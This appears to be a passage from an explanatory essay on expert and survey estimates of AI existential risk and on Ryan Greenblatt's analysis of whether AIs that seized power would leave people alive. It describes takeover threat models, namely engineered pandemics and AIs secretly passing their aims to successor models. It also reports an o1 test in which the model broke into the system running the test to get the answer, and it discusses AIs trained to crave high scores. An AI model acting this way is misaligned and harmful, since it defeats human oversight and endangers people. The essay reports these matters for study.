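Sinha counts at least one wave of public alarm about AI safety every year since a 2023 open letter called for a pause on giant AI experiments. Predictions of rapid progress are much older. The organisers of a 1956 conference at Dartmouth College hoped ten people could make significant progress towards human-like AI in two months. The writer and computer scientist Cal Newport notes that people have predicted self-improving machines since the 1960s. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport (2026) says that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence, or even whether one is possible.

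This is a good reason to distrust confident predictions about timing, but it is poor evidence about the risk. If a prediction of extinction came true, nobody would be left to record it. Most of the warnings were also about AIs more powerful than those that existed at the time. For example, Jacob Coxon warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that date hasn't passed yet.

Even a large yearly risk would probably have produced no disaster so far. If the risk had been 5% a year since the 2023 letter, the chance of avoiding disaster for the first three years would have been 86%. Someone who initially thought this risk and no risk were equally likely should now lower their probability for the 5% risk only slightly, from 50% to 46%.

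Sceptics' forecasts can also be checked against events. The 2023 case for the bullseye framework put AGI "decades away at minimum". Since then, AIs have produced the hundreds of mathematical results that helped to persuade Christiano that danger could come within a year. The argument from failed earlier alarms has weakened more than any other argument for a low estimate, because it holds only while AI keeps falling short of predictions.

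### The same news moves sceptics differently

Some sceptics doubt that anyone will build superintelligence soon, while others expect it but think people can manage it. The two groups can give almost identical estimates of the chance of catastrophe. Suppose Ana thinks there is a 5% chance of superintelligence by 2040, and a 40% chance that it would cause a catastrophe if built. Ben puts these chances at 90% and 2%. The table shows how they might respond to two kinds of news, assuming that only superintelligence could cause the catastrophe.

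| | Superintelligence by 2040 | Catastrophe if it arrives | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana today | 5% | 40% | 2% |
| Ben today | 90% | 2% | 1.8% |
| Ana, after AI research speeds up sharply | 50% | 40% | 20% |
| Ben, after AI research speeds up sharply | 95% | 2% | 1.9% |
| Ana, after safety controls repeatedly fail | 5% | 50% | 2.5% |
| Ben, after safety controls repeatedly fail | 90% | 20% | 18% |

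The mathematical results of 2026 should therefore worry people like Ana, and the Hugging Face attack should worry people like Ben. Newport, like Ana, doubts that superintelligence is close. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell did too in a 2023 public debate with LeCun and others. According to *Munk AI debate*, a commentary on the event, she thought AI capable of threatening humanity wouldn't appear in the foreseeable future.

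LeCun has something in common with both. According to the commentary, he argues that language models have fundamental limits but that other research, such as his own, could overcome them. In October 2026 he told an audience in Seoul that AI improves gradually across many fields, so an AI that suddenly dominates humanity is impossible. *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026) also quotes him as saying that, with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets. He said that today's AI mostly reproduces existing human knowledge, except in mathematics and software. AIs would need those two fields most to improve themselves, so the exception matters for his claim that progress will stay gradual.

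He had earlier called a very sudden takeoff "utterly impossible". A commenter in *Transcript and brief response to Twitter conversation* understood him to be saying that people should push ahead, manage problems as they arise and reconsider if things look bleak. That plan works only if the danger becomes apparent while there is still time to act.

A sceptic can also accept where AI is heading but doubt how fast it will get there. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026), by the philosopher Dan Williams, allows for this view by separating claims about AI's direction from claims about speed and scale. Narayanan's recent position is similar. He expects people to keep doing the parts of research that are hard to specify, which would keep them in control even if AIs did every well-defined task. But he thinks this could break down if AIs ran the whole process of building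 their successors, and he would rather governments regulate that process than limit the computing power developers use.

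## What surveys and forecasting tournaments have found

Most of the estimates so far come from people who chose to publish them, and people with strong views are more likely to do so. Survey organisers put the same question to many people, including some who would never have volunteered an answer, but the results still depend heavily on whom they ask and how they word the question.

Surveys usually report two averages. The median is the middle answer when you put the answers in order. The mean is the total divided by the number of answers, so a few very high estimates can pull it well above the median.

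### AI safety leaders

In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small event for leading figures in the field, asked invitees: "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" Fifty-nine attendees agreed to make their answers public. The median was 25% and the mean 34%. The answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with half between 14% and 50%.

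The question doesn't mention AI, so the answers cover other causes too. One respondent thought killing everyone would be fairly hard and worried mostly about knock-on effects of new technology, such as a nuclear war after civilisation collapsed.

Respondents also understood "disempowerment" in conflicting ways. One wouldn't count a future as disempowerment if people's considered preferences still had a major influence on it, even if humans as they are today no longer existed. Another counted only futures in which few or no human values survive, which excluded a deliberate handover to AI successors that share many human values. A third put extinction below 10% and disempowerment higher, but added that disempowerment might not be bad. A fourth asked how much control most people have over their time even now.

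These readings can change an answer a lot. Suppose two respondents both give a 5% chance of extinction and a 40% chance that AIs with broadly human values will permanently run the world. If only one of them counts the second outcome as disempowerment, that respondent will answer 45% and the other will answer 5%.

One critic also objected that the organisers had picked guests partly because they agreed with a particular circle of thinkers, sent them essays by central members of that circle, polled them, and then presented the results as the view of the field's leaders. The critic guessed that this circle accounts for perhaps 30% of thinking about AI safety. An organiser replied that attendees' votes soon decided which essays got the most attention, and that many people had probably answered the poll before reading the essays.

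Another critic listed five camps that a representative sample would need, including MIRI, campaigners for a pause and academic machine learning researchers. An attendee thought that about half of them had decent representation. Missing camps could bias the median in either direction, since more people from MIRI would raise it and more academics would probably lower it. But the biggest selection effect occurs before invitations go out because, as the organisers acknowledged, people who think the risk is tiny rarely make a career of reducing it.

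Disagreement about when AGI will arrive explains little of the spread in risk estimates. Nearly three-quarters of respondents gave AGI at least an even chance of arriving by 2035. Those who expected it sooner tended to give higher risks, but the correlation was only −0.25, so expected dates account for about 6% of the variation.

### A broader panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) draws on a wider group, the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The panel's experts include AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

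In May and June 2026 the panel estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe, meaning one in which over a tenth of humanity dies within five years. The panel gave separate estimates for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI is merely a capable assistant. In the rapid one, by 2030 it matches or beats the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert answered as follows:

| AI progress | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
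|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

If progress is rapid, the median expert gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe of this size from any cause by 2100.

The 10% and the safety leaders' 25% can't be compared directly because the two groups were estimating different things. LEAP's question includes a disaster that kills a billion people and leaves the rest to rebuild, but it excludes a bloodless takeover, so a forecaster who was certain that AIs would seize power and then treat everyone kindly would answer 0%.

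Combining the two scenarios into one overall probability requires knowing how likely each is. If each has an even chance, the overall probability is 6% by 2100. LEAP had asked about the scenarios in 2025, but not how likely each was. As a critic explains in *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the panel instead predicted what share of its members would say in 2030 that the world most resembled each scenario. The average expert's prediction for the rapid scenario was 23%.

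The 23% is the share of the panel that experts expected to call progress rapid, not the probability of rapid progress. An expert who is sure that progress will be moderate might still expect a quarter of the panel to call it rapid. The institute's report originally presented the answers as probabilities, and the institute corrected it after the criticism.

LEAP also asked about smaller disasters, which the superforecasters considered more likely than the experts did. The superforecasters gave a 70% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050, compared with 62% from the experts and 35% from the public. The superforecasters' low estimates for extinction therefore don't come from a general belief that AI is harmless.

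### How large AI's effect will be

In an earlier round, held in April and May 2026, LEAP asked how much AI would affect society by 2040. Panellists used a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, on which credit cards rank at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that experts on average gave a 35% chance to level 8, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10.

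The scale measures only the size of AI's impact, so eutopia and extinction could both rank at level 10. Still, extinction by 2040 would presumably count as level 10, so the experts' average probability for it should be no more than about 11%.

On a separate question, about 58% of experts and 70% of superforecasters expected AI to be good for the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42% of the public. These answers are compatible with the catastrophe estimates, since someone can expect a good result and still give disaster a 10% chance.

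LEAP had asked the same panel the question about 2040 nine months earlier. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap between the groups roughly halved because the superforecasters' average rose more.

Some of these answers may already be out of date. The median expert on the panel predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed. The panel also answered before the autumn's mathematical results, which changed several forecasters' minds.

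### The 2023 survey of AI researchers

The largest survey to ask AI researchers about extinction is now three years old. In October 2023, the research group AI Impacts wrote to everyone it could reach who had published at six leading AI venues the year before. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports that 2,778 people answered, 15% of those with working email addresses. AI Impacts offered each respondent $50 and didn't mention risk in the invitation.

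The 2023 results come from AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). Respondents had to assume that AI would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and then divide 100% probability among five possible long-run effects on humanity. A 2019 survey, *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), had used the same five categories.

| Long-run effect | Median, 2019 | Median, 2023 | Mean, 2023 |
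|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good, such as rapid growth in human flourishing | 20% | 10% | 23% |
| On balance good | 27% | 25% | 29% |
| More or less neutral | 16% | 20% | 21% |
| On balance bad | 10% | 15% | 18% |
| Extremely bad, such as human extinction | 2% | 5% | 9% |

The medians don't add up to 100% because each row's median can come from a different respondent. In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, and most of the pessimists gave at least 5% to an extremely good one.

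Grace and colleagues also asked directly about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Each respondent saw one of three versions of the question, chosen at random:

| Cause and deadline | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no deadline | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI, no deadline | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

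People gave the second row a higher probability than the first. It should be no higher, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause the disaster. With groups this large, the difference is unlikely to be chance. Perhaps naming a particular way for things to go wrong made disaster easier to imagine. Whatever the reason, many respondents can't have had a settled figure in mind before they read the question.

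On the five-way question, the mean probability of "extremely bad" outcomes was 9%, well below the 16.2% for extinction or disempowerment. Some researchers may think that disempowerment wouldn't be extremely bad, as one of the safety leaders suggested. Or people may assign less probability to disaster when they have to divide 100% among five outcomes, four of them milder.

Katja Grace, who leads the survey, warns in AI Impacts' *FAQ* (October 2025) against reporting its result as a 5% chance of extinction, as news reports often do. Nobody knows how much of the 5% is for literal extinction, but Grace sees some evidence that the share is low, because respondents who wrote comments often mentioned other disasters.

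Critics have suggested that worried researchers were more likely to take part. AI Impacts persuasively replies that the median was also 5% among respondents who had thought only a little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines, and who are therefore unlikely to have joined the survey out of fear of AI. Almost everyone who started the survey finished it, so the questions about extinction didn't drive sceptics away.

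However, the median chance researchers gave an extremely bad outcome was suspiciously stable, at 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Between the last two surveys, the year by which they thought AI had an even chance of being able to do every task moved from 2060 to 2047. If faster progress leaves less time to make AI safe, this should have raised their estimate of the risk at least slightly. Some respondents may choose 5% to mean "unlikely, but worth worrying about", regardless of new evidence.

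The researchers surveyed underestimated how quickly AI would progress. They expected AI to need another 22 years to prove theorems good enough for the top mathematics journals. Three years later, AIs produced hundreds of new mathematical results in about a month. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but in October 2025 it still described the results as "coming soon", so people continue to quote the 2023 answers.

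### The 2022 tournament

Researchers know a lot about AI but may be poor forecasters. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament therefore brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers. From June to October 2022 they made forecasts, explained their reasoning and tried to change each other's minds, and those who succeeded earned money.

The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median expert gave about 3%. For extinction from any cause, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives medians of 1% for superforecasters and 6% for experts. Few people changed their minds, even among those who argued the most.

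Selection affected this study too. About 42% of the experts, but only 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long been concerned about AI. About half the experts and a fifth of the superforecasters dropped out. The experts who stayed were willing to spend months debating existential risk, and they may have been unusually open to dramatic predictions.

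Forecasters who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for engineered diseases and nuclear war. Detailed knowledge of AI can't easily explain that, so the forecasters probably differed in something more general, such as how fragile they think civilisation is.

### How accurate were they?

By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. Four of them concerned AI progress, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the average probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

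| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

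Both groups underestimated how fast AI would progress, the superforecasters by more. Fast general progress in AI would produce all four results, so it is safest to treat them as a single piece of evidence. Someone who had trusted the two groups equally on the speed of AI progress should then give about 72% of the weight to the experts' view and 28% to the superforecasters'.

This should raise the superforecasters' 0.38% a lot if it was low mainly because they doubted that powerful AI would arrive soon, as Ana did in the earlier example. The increase should be much smaller if they expected powerful AI but thought people could control it, as Ben did.

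The superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, and the experts were further off. In 2024 hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. The experts expected faster technological change, which made their forecasts more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI but less accurate on hydrogen.

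The Forecasting Research Institute then checked whether the more accurate forecasters gave higher or lower estimates of existential risk. It found almost no correlation, so neither optimists nor pessimists about AI can claim that the best short-range forecasters agree with them.

But the test could hardly have found much. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament had nearly the same scores, which makes it hard to tell whom to trust. Many of the questions were also about things that change slowly or rarely happen, and individual forecasters did worse on average than a simple rule that predicted no change. A person could score well by expecting little to change, but that approach would fail if takeoff began.

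### When the two sides worked together

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out why the two sides disagreed. It recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics. The concerned group consisted of experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and by others in effective altruism. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. Over eight weeks the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical concerned participant spent 31.

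At the start, the median concerned participant gave a 25% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.1%. By the end, the medians were 20% and 0.12%. Even this small change may have had little to do with the discussions, since half of the concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4.

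The two groups understood each other's arguments well enough to summarise them. They also largely agreed that powerful AI was coming. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in over 95% of economically relevant fields, and the concerned group gave 88%. So these sceptics resembled Ben more than Ana, although they expected the transition to take far longer. Their median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, compared with 2045 for the concerned group.

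Participants then looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would bring the two sides closer together. One of the best was whether METR, a group that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute calculated that learning the answer would, on average, shrink the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

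One of the study's worked examples shows why a good question can change people's estimates so little. A sceptic gives catastrophe a 1% chance and an alarming discovery by 2030 a 20% chance. The sceptic's estimate of catastrophe rises to 3.37% if the discovery occurs and falls to 0.41% if it doesn't. Weighted by their probabilities, these estimates must average to the original 1%, because anyone who expects on balance to become more worried should be more worried already. The discovery more than triples the sceptic's estimate but still leaves it far below 20%.

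The result applies to single questions, so several alarming discoveries together could have a larger effect. The sceptics generally distrusted long theoretical arguments but said real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would change their minds. The attack on Hugging Face in 2026 came closer to such a demonstration than anything they had seen in 2023.

### What the study counted as a catastrophe

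The study counted a disaster as existential if humanity died out, or if its population stayed below one million or its economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. Ryan Greenblatt objected that this definition covers only about a quarter of the existential catastrophes to be expected from AI takeover. Greenblatt thinks AIs that seized power would probably build an enormous economy and keep some people alive. Humanity would then be permanently disempowered, but the study would not count this as an existential disaster.

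The groups still disagreed when a different measure was used. The median concerned participant gave a 32% chance that more than 60% of humans would die within a five-year period before 2100, while the median sceptic gave 1%. The groups weren't asked for the chance of a takeover that most people survive, so nobody knows whether they would have agreed more about that.

They agreed more about the distant future. Over the next thousand years, the concerned group saw a 40% chance, and the sceptics a 30% chance, that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives very poor on average. If the sceptics had spread their 30% evenly over the thousand years, about 2.3 percentage points would have fallen before 2100. Their 0.12% forecast for 2100 is much lower partly because it covers a narrower set of disasters, and perhaps also because they expect the most dangerous AI to come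 later.

The institute chose the sceptics because they disagreed with the case for high risk. Some readers took the study as evidence that this case is weak, since careful people had spent 80 hours on it and were not persuaded. That result is weaker evidence against the case than it would be if the participants had started with no opinion. The concerned group didn't adopt the sceptics' view either.

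### Do sceptics simply know less about AI safety?

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) looked for the beliefs behind this disagreement. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine learning conference, and 111 responded. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", and said how well they knew various technical terms.

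The answers formed two clusters. Some respondents saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to think that future AIs would have no goals of their own, that people could switch them off, and that others exaggerate the danger. The rest saw AI as an agent that might escape control, and expected advanced AIs to develop a drive to preserve themselves. Even so, 77% of all respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

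Many of the experts didn't know the basic ideas of AI safety. About 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had heard only the name. Of those who knew about scalable oversight (ways to supervise AIs more capable than people), 15% thought we could always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it.

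The evidence that learning about AI safety makes people more worried about AI is weak. Knowing about instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that people overstate the risks, so it accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief. The correlation could also arise because people who are already worried are more likely to read about AI safety. Only about ten respondents were safety researchers, and most of them came from the fellowship programme that supported the survey.

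Field also gave each respondent a short text to read. Some got a warning about AI from a well-known researcher, and others got an ordinary news article that didn't mention existential risk. Opinions barely changed in either group. A few minutes' reading is a weak test, but the sceptics in the 2023 study spent 80 hours on the subject and their estimates rose by only 0.02 percentage points. If ignorance were the main cause of low estimates, that much study should have raised them more.

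### How much weight the numbers can bear

Survey results can depend heavily on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a slightly altered version of the 2023 researchers' question to people attending a Harvard event on the subject. Before the event, their mean answer was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' 16.2%. The paper suggests this is largely because people who attend such an event are already interested in the danger.

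The form of the answer also affects people's estimates, especially of small probabilities. In a survey connected with the 2022 tournament, college graduates estimated the risk of extinction from AI. Some first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and gave their answer as "1 in" some number. Their estimates were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in percentages. A difference that large would turn a 5% risk into about 1 in 20 million.

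Experts and superforecasters are more used to probabilities, so they would probably be less affected. AI Impacts points out that a researcher who meant one in a million would be more likely to type 0% or 1% than 5%. But the finding is a reason not to read much into the exact size of very low estimates. A superforecaster who writes 0.38% may not be able to tell it apart from 0.1% or 1%.

A crowd can also agree without adding any evidence. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) gave 241 AI models the question that researchers were asked in 2023. The models' median answer was 10%, and 90% of their answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. The middle 90% of the human researchers' answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

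The models' similar answers are less impressive than similar answers from 241 people working independently would be, because the models learned from much of the same writing, including earlier surveys. 18% of their explanations mentioned polls, experts or forecasters. Kauk therefore doubts that the answers are independent judgements. The same problem affects people to a lesser degree. Safety researchers read each other's essays, and in the 2023 study one of the best predictors of whether participants would change their minds was whether their peers did.

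Combining forecasts helps with short-range questions. In the 2022 tournament, the group's median forecast was much more accurate than the typical individual's. But combining forecasts helps by cancelling out errors in different directions. Nearly everyone in the tournament underestimated AI progress, so combining their answers could not have corrected that error.

Surveys are much better evidence of what people believe than of what will happen. In 2023, more than a third of the researchers surveyed gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, so worry about AI is not limited to a few outsiders. But experts do not agree on a probability that a politician could defer to, whether 0.4%, 5% or 25%.

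More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists, which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and experts 9%. The answers will show which group better understood the speed of AI progress, but not how AIs would treat people once AIs no longer needed them, which forecasters can judge only from arguments.

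## Would AIs that seized power leave people alive?

In September 2025 notes for Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt estimated that if misaligned AIs took over, the chance of human extinction would be about 25% and the expected share of people killed would be about 50%. The second figure is an average over the ways a takeover could go, with everyone dying in a quarter of cases and an average of about 35% of people dying in the rest (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51). Greenblatt calls the notes "pretty low-effort" and the topic very speculative.

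Like MIRI, he expects that if AIs with no reason at all to keep people alive held all the power, everyone would die, probably as a side effect of the AIs' industry. But he thinks AIs that took over would probably have at least a weak reason to spare people.

### What would kill people

Greenblatt considers three causes of death:

| Cause | Deaths short of extinction or including it | Chance of extinction |
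|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% chance that a large share of people die | 15% |
| Killing that helps AIs take or keep power | 25% of people die on average | 5% |
| An active wish to kill or alter people | 8% chance that many people die | 4% |

The 5% applies only if industrial expansion hasn't already killed everyone, so it adds about 4 percentage points. The three causes total about 23%, which Greenblatt rounds to 25%.

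Industrial expansion could kill people through waste heat, as MIRI also argues, or through AIs taking the whole planet apart for materials. Greenblatt expects industrial expansion to kill about 30% of people on average. Of those 30 percentage points, 15 come from extinction, 7 from cases where most people die, and roughly 7 from cases where fewer people die.

AIs might also kill people to seize power or keep it. An engineered pandemic could stop people from fighting back, and an AI with only partial control might kill most of the population to keep that control. Greenblatt also counts deaths from failed attempts that come before the successful one.

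Finally, AIs learn a lot about humans during training, so they could end up with odd preferences about them. They might want to change people so drastically that it amounted to killing them. Greenblatt thinks this is unlikely, because an AI that reflected on its aims would probably settle on something less specific than the condition of the people alive now.

### The price of sparing people

For the AIs, the main downside of protecting people from industrial expansion would be delay. As the universe expands, galaxies move out of reach, so AIs that set out later can reach fewer of them. Greenblatt thinks the delay would probably be under a month and very likely under a year. AIs that plan to use billions of galaxies would lose well under a billionth of their long-run resources by waiting that long.

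AIs that seized power could keep people alive without keeping the Earth habitable. They could grow at full speed until they had enough industry to build shelters, pause while they moved everyone inside, and then resume growing, even if that ruined the planet. Keeping the Earth habitable would take more resources, but Greenblatt thinks it would probably still take less than a billionth of what the AIs had. Scanning everyone's brains and running the minds on computers might take about a trillionth.

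Christiano made a similar estimate earlier, in a comment on Soares's post *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023). He guessed that AIs would gain between a billionth and a trillionth of their resources by killing people. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. He argued that people would willingly spend much more than that to save strangers' lives, or even to treat fictional characters well.

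AIs wouldn't necessarily spare people just because doing so would take few resources. Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), imagines AIs that surround the Sun with solar collectors. To leave a gap for sunlight to reach the Earth, they would have to give up about half a billionth of the Sun's output. The same share of the businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is $77, and Arnault won't send a stranger $77 just because he can afford it. Greenblatt's estimate is consistent with this argument, since he also expects that AIs with no motive to spare people would kill everyone. He and Yudkowsky disagree about how likely AIs are to have such a motive.

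Some people hope AIs would be too easygoing to take all the sunlight. Yudkowsky's counterexample is a 2024 test of OpenAI's o1 model, which had to break into a program that had failed to start. The model found a way into the system that ran the test, started a new copy of the program and made it output the answer. Companies want AIs that try this hard because they solve more problems. Greenblatt thinks some AIs might not want rapid growth, but this lowers his estimate only slightly. If several AIs shared power, one fast-growing group could cause the damage unless the others stopped it.

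### From an 85% chance of a motive to a 25% risk

Greenblatt gives an 85% chance that AIs would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and about a 20% chance that a small motive wouldn't be enough. The chance that AIs have a motive and that it is enough is therefore 0.85 × 0.80, or 68%, which he rounds to 70%.

A small motive could fail because the AIs are impatient. If they care mainly about the near future, even a month's delay might seem expensive. (Impatient AIs are also less likely to take over, since they would gain less from a long plan and might prefer to make a deal with people.)

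Competition between AIs could have the same effect. A delay of a few days hardly matters to AIs as a group, but it could determine which of two rivals gets most of the resources. Christiano thought such conflict was the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. The AIs might also never get around to saving anyone, just as companies rarely do a good job of tiny tasks unrelated to their business.

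Greenblatt also sees a 30% chance that the motive is much stronger, enough for the AIs to devote more than a thousandth of their resources to it. This would usually overcome those obstacles, so he lowers the 20% to 15%. The chance that people are safe from industrial expansion becomes 0.85 × 0.85, or 72%, leaving a 28% chance that it kills a large share of them. He lowers this to about 25% because the AIs might not want to expand quickly.

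He doesn't explain why extinction makes up 15 of those 25 points, but the figure matches the 15% chance that AIs have no motive to spare anyone. This suggests he expects indifferent AIs to kill everyone and AIs with too weak a motive to leave some survivors. If so, the estimate depends more on the 85% chance that AIs have some motive to spare people than on any other number.

### Kindness and trade

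AIs might spare people because they care about them slightly, or through trade, where someone else rewards them for it. In the discussion that followed, Greenblatt gave roughly a 50% chance that AIs would be kind enough to want people alive, and said that trade was even more important. If the two are independent, a combined chance of 85% requires trade to supply a motive in 70% of the cases where kindness doesn't (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85).

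The simplest kind of trade is with aliens. AIs spreading through space might eventually meet a civilisation that wanted humans to survive and would offer resources in exchange. AIs that expected such a meeting would have a reason to keep people alive until then. Only a small fraction of civilisations would need to care, because keeping humans alive takes so few resources.

A stranger possibility is acausal trade, in which two parties who can never communicate each act on a prediction of what the other will do. Suppose a distant civilisation has kept control of its AIs and has more planets than it needs. It runs simulations of AIs that believe they have just taken over a world, and rewards those that spare the inhabitants. An AI that had just taken over the Earth might not be able to tell whether it was in such a simulation.

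Suppose an AI that spares people loses one planet if its world is real and gains ten if its world is a simulation. If *p* is the chance that it is in a simulation, sparing people gains it planets on average when 10*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, so it should spare them whenever *p* is above 1 in 11.

Replying to Greenblatt on Twitter, Soares called the trade outcome "somewhat specific and narrow" and was sceptical of giving it more than a 50% chance. He argued that a civilisation that could pay to save humans could spend the same resources on countless other things. Greenblatt accepts that most civilisations might have better uses for their money, and that AIs might not care about some of these kinds of trade.

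A reader of the Redwood Research notes put the chance of even slight care, from all sources, at no more than 10–15%, most of it from trade with aliens. The reader thought few aliens would be kind in the right way, because they would have to miss humans so much that a trillion other happy beings couldn't make up for the loss.

The trade argument deserves less confidence than the argument from kindness, because researchers can study how existing AIs treat people, but they have never observed an alien civilisation and don't know what one would pay for.

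### Fifty stars for each person

A billionth of the reachable universe is still an enormous amount. If there are about 4 × 10^20 reachable stars, a billionth is 400 billion, or 50 for each of the eight billion people alive today. An AI could prefer a world with people in it without thinking each person was worth 50 stars.

An AI that cares about people 1% as much as about its main aim might give them nothing. One commenter compared this to buying fruit. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents will spend their whole fruit budget on peaches, rather than 1% of it on apples.

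Greenblatt replies that he means a different kind of caring, in which an AI would give up a small share of its resources to spare people even after learning how vast those resources were. He admits that an AI concerned only with how matter ends up arranged wouldn't do this. But many people think the way he describes, and even someone devoted to doing as much good as possible probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain an extra galaxy.

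The commenter thought this described humans better than AIs trained by reinforcement learning. Greenblatt's account of how a takeover might happen partly supports this objection. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ryan Greenblatt* (2026), he describes AIs that developers accidentally train to crave high scores, and that eventually take over because doing so reliably gets them those scores. Craving high scores wouldn't make an AI care whether people live. Such AIs could still have picked up some concern for people from human writing, as Nesov expects, but that concern would have to survive the training that made them willing to take over.

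### Care that people would hate

Soares thinks an AI's weak preferences about humans would probably become distorted, as he and Yudkowsky argued in their book's supplement. If an AI replaced people with a version it liked better, Soares would count that as killing them. The reader who gave 10–15% imagined crude simulated humans who praise the AI all day.

Greenblatt would count these outcomes as deaths too and includes them in his 4% for active motives. He gives them a low probability because he thinks respecting what existing beings want is a fairly natural aim. An AI with that aim wouldn't replace people who wanted to stay as they were.

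Critics answered that humans are the only example of this, and that humans evolved in groups where they had to get along. They also argued that developers who could make an AI respect people's wishes would have solved most of the alignment problem, and there would be no takeover.

This last argument is only partly right. An AI could care enough about people to give up a billionth of the universe for them, but not the rest, so an AI that cares slightly about people could still take over. But a takeover would be evidence that training had gone badly wrong, so AIs that take over may be less kind than the average AI.

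### A weaker AI has more reason to kill

People would pose little threat to a superintelligence in full control, though, as MIRI points out, they might still build a rival one. Soares argues that killing people would be easier than watching them forever. But watching them would take few resources. One commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* pointed out that even several superintelligent guards for each person would use little energy compared with what the person needs to live.

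An AI only slightly more capable than humanity couldn't rely on guards, because people might fire missiles at its computers, sabotage its factories or build a rival AI. If it already had enough robots to manage without people, releasing a deadly virus might be the simplest way to secure its position. Greenblatt agrees that less powerful AIs would probably kill more people.

Greenblatt points out, however, that leaders of human coups often try to avoid bloodshed and usually kill a small share of the population. A critic replied that coup leaders want people to rule over, which an AI wouldn't. Greenblatt answered that rulers who live off mineral wealth don't need many citizens either. Mass killing could also provoke people to fight back while they still had a chance, or make the AI lose its human allies. An AI that could gain power gradually might do better to wait.

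On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he describes one way to do this, in which AIs working inside an AI company secretly give the next model their own aims. They wouldn't need to kill anyone to do it. But an AI that expected a rival to move first might not have time for such a slow plan. Having many misaligned AIs in different situations also raises the chance that at least one would benefit from mass death.

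People who expect the first successful takeover to come from a superintelligence can therefore accept Greenblatt's 5% more easily than people who expect it to come from an AI barely capable of taking over.

### Are stored copies survivors?

AIs might scan people's brains instead of protecting their bodies. Greenblatt counts these people as survivors only if they consented, and he counts a stored copy as dead if nobody ever runs it.

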